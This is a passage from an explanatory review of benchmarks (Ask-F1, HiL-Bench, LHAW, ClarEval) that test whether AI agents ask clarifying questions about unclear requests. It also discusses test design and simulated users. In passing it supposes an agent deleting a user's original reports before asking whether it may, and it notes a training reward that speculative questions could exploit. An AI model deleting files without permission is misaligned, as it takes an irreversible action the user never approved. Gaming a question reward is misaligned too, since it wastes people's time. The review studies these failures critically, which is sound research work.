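Suppose the request about the reports folder has four gaps: how old "old" is, where the archive is, how to name the archived files, and whether the agent may delete the originals. The agent asks six questions. Three address different gaps, and the other three are about things the user has already said. Precision is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50, recall is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, and Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 ÷ 1.25 = 0.60.

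This kind of average stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. If it asked 50 questions and covered each gap once, it would have perfect recall but a score of 0.15.

Ask-F1 doesn't account for how serious a missed gap is. The agent scores 0.60 whether the gap it missed was the file names, which take minutes to fix, or the permission to delete, which could leave the user without the reports. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) instead describes a benchmark based on regret, which generally means how much worse an outcome is than the best one available. Such a measure can give more weight to a dangerous gap.

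Ask-F1 also doesn't account for timing, so an agent that deletes the originals and then asks whether it may delete them gets full credit for the question. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), when GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions, their first came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the task, respectively. Finally, Ask-F1 can't reward an agent for correctly not asking, because recall is undefined for a task with no gaps.

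### Training, instructions and newer models

Elfeki and colleagues trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that identified a detail missing from the task and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end, it also received points equal to the share of missing details it had found. Both copies asked better questions and passed more of the 30 new tasks in their own field. Each also asked better questions in the other field, which suggests that the training taught more than facts about databases or software.

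The reward encourages speculative questions, though. On a task with four gaps, a new hit is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a hit is above about 15%. The model also never practised on a task where it should have asked no questions.

In a May follow-up, *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding tools. With ordinary settings, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 passed 7% of the tasks, and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 passed 3%. Some tools discourage or prevent questions once the agent has started writing code. The researchers then added a second way to ask, advice on when to use it, and warnings that the agent would fail if it didn't. Codex's pass rate rose to 53%, but Claude Code's rose only to 15%. Claude Code did better when the researchers stopped it from inferring answers from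 the existing code.

Those instructions suit a test in which every task has gaps. They would probably lead to many needless questions if requests were clear, but HiL-Bench can't test this because it has no clear requests.

Newer models do much better. Muse Wonder 1.0 leads the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 79.7, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 and Grok 4.7 with 76.0. GPT-5.3 Codex is last with 4.3. The scores look like percentages of tasks passed, but Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3 there and 24 in the original results, so it is safest to compare models only within the leaderboard. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, and some models may have trained on them or on similar ones. Even so, the best models now score about as well as early-2026 models did when the tasks had no missing information.

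A high score on HiL-Bench doesn't mean that a model will ask for clarification in other tests. GPT-6.1 Terra scores 68.0 on the HiL-Bench leaderboard, yet it asked about only one of the 28 ambiguous references in EgoUseBench. HiL-Bench's instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it can't find out. EgoUseBench's instructions only list asking among the available actions. The different instructions may explain much of the gap, although the tasks differ in many other ways.

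### Removing information by degrees

HiL-Bench can't show how much a particular detail matters, since any unresolved gap fails the task. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, remove information in measured amounts. Their method has four steps:

1. A model splits a complete instruction into pieces. It rates how badly the task would fail without each piece and how easily an agent could guess it, both from 0 to 1.
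2. It ranks the pieces by importance × (1 − guessability). If the archive's location rates 1 for importance and 0.5 for guessability, its priority is 0.5.
3. It takes out one or two pieces. It can delete them, replace them with something vague ("the file") or use a generic phrase ("appropriate format").
4. Agents try each version several times. A gap is critical if they always fail, divergent if the results vary, and benign if they always succeed.

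The benign versions are useful for catching needless questions. The researchers also discard versions in which the removal creates a different but complete task. For example, deleting "between the ages of 18 and 34" from a request to find users leaves a clear request to find all users.

On one set of tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 passed every complete version, 60.5% of the versions missing one piece of information and 38.7% of those missing two. When it could ask a simulated user questions, it passed 73.7% of the versions missing one piece and 80.6% of those missing two. Four of the five models also did better with two pieces missing than with one when they could ask. Missing information may be easier to notice when there is more of it, but the two groups contained different tasks, which could also explain the difference.

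A test should count questions. On the same tasks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 percentage points from asking, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions. Agents also ask fewer questions when the user's time is scarce. Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs when Pu and colleagues told it that the user was waiting to help, and 124 when they told it that the user was a busy executive.

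Vague wording can be harder for agents to handle than deleted details, because a phrase like "the file" still looks like an instruction. LHAW's released tasks use only deletion, but *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) also tests vague terms. It uses three versions of each of 750 programming problems: one without its goal, one without some technical requirements, and one with a precise term replaced by a vague one, such as "clean up".

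In one comparison, GPT-4o solved 89.0% of the clarified problems, but only 10.4% of problems with missing requirements, 9.8% with a missing goal and 6.7% with a vague term. The three unclear kinds differ by only a handful of problems, but most of the eleven coding agents in the main test also took longest to clarify vague terms.

ClarEval's main addition is a penalty for making the user wait. A detail that the agent obtains in turn *t* counts for 1 ÷ log₂(*t* + 1), which is 1 in the first turn, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third. GPT-5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing requirements in an average of 1.5 turns. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% in 2.4 turns, often because it asked one question, waited for the answer, and only then identified another it needed to ask.

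The three benchmarks score combined questions differently. ClarEval rewards an agent that asks about the cut-off date and the archive's location in one message. HiL-Bench gives that message credit for at most one gap, and LHAW's automatic judge counts compound questions as a fault. An agent could therefore rise in one ranking and fall in another just by changing how it groups its questions.

### Controls from experiments with children

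A test needs clear requests as well as ambiguous ones, or an agent that always asks will get a top score. Beck and colleagues' envelope game included both, so a child could not pass by always waiting or never waiting.

Tests of agents need matched pairs of unclear and complete requests, such as "clean up the old reports folder" and "move every report from before 2024 into the archive, and change nothing else". If the folder and the tools are the same, a difference in how often the agent asks must come from the wording. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs unclear tasks with versions in which the agent should act, and Huang and colleagues compare each run of an unclear task with runs of the complete version. Matsnev tests both complete and incomplete goals, and Su and Cardie include about four clear rewrites of each ambiguous question.

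Five-year-olds can recognise good questions before they can invent them, so a test should measure the two skills separately. Su and Cardie come closest to this, with one test of labelling ambiguity and another of asking. A fuller test would have a model choose between two ready-made questions and then write its own for the same task.

Some of the five-year-olds in Lyon hesitated over the two bananas without asking, and most tests of agents would miss that hesitation. Huang and colleagues count only explicit requests, so an agent that notices in its private reasoning that an instruction has two meanings, but doesn't ask, gets the same score as one that saw only one meaning. This matters to developers because an instruction to speak up can help only the agent that noticed. An agent's stated confidence and written reasoning may indicate doubt, but neither necessarily reflects how it reached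 its decision.

| Test | Includes cases where asking is unnecessary | Counts needless questions | Tests recognition separately | Looks for unspoken doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiL-Bench | No | Yes | No | Only in failed attempts |
| EgoUseBench | Yes, but not matched | Each question uses up a step | No | No |
| LHAW | Yes, the benign versions | Yes | No | No |
| ClarEval | No | Only as extra turns | No | No |
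| Su and Cardie | Yes, including matched rewrites | Yes | Yes | No |

### Simulated users

Most of these tests use a model or a script in place of the user. The simulated user in HiL-Bench has the exact answer to every gap, replies at once and never gives a vague reply like "just tidy it". If a real user gave a usable answer to each question 80% of the time, an agent that asked about all four gaps would get everything it needed in only 41% of tasks.

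In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 models play the customer in the same 165 customer service tasks, with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with models. A simulated customer might open with a name, email address, order number and date, while a person would write that they need help with a return. Very short messages made up 29% of people's turns and 1% of GPT-4o's. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic, and prompting one model with a description of how people behave made it match them less well overall.

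Zhou and colleagues also found that people often disagreed with the automatic scoring. People considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations scored as failures. In 33% of those scored as successes, they thought the agent had failed or only partly succeeded.

Simulated users can also make a task harder. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) sorted shopping tasks by how often an agent succeeded in five tries with a simulated customer. The agent then succeeded with 39.0% of Americans on tasks where it had succeeded three times, and with 30.8% on tasks where it had always failed. Some of the second result is expected, because five failures in a row often involve bad luck, and the task will look easier when anyone tries it again. Likewise, the simulated users in PersonaCUABench often added requirements that weren't in the task.

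Testing with a single simulated user also misses differences between people. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of white Americans who spoke standard American English and 39.4% of Black Americans who spoke African American English. Changing only the model that played the customer changed the success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%, a difference large enough to change the rankings on a leaderboard.

Both studies concern customer service, so the size of the error could differ for coding or file management. Zhou and colleagues recommend that researchers keep using simulated users for broad comparisons. Researchers would then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and check whether the agents still rank in the same order. When those tasks test clarifying questions, the participants should include some people who are busy, some who don't know the answer, and some who haven't yet decided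 what they want.
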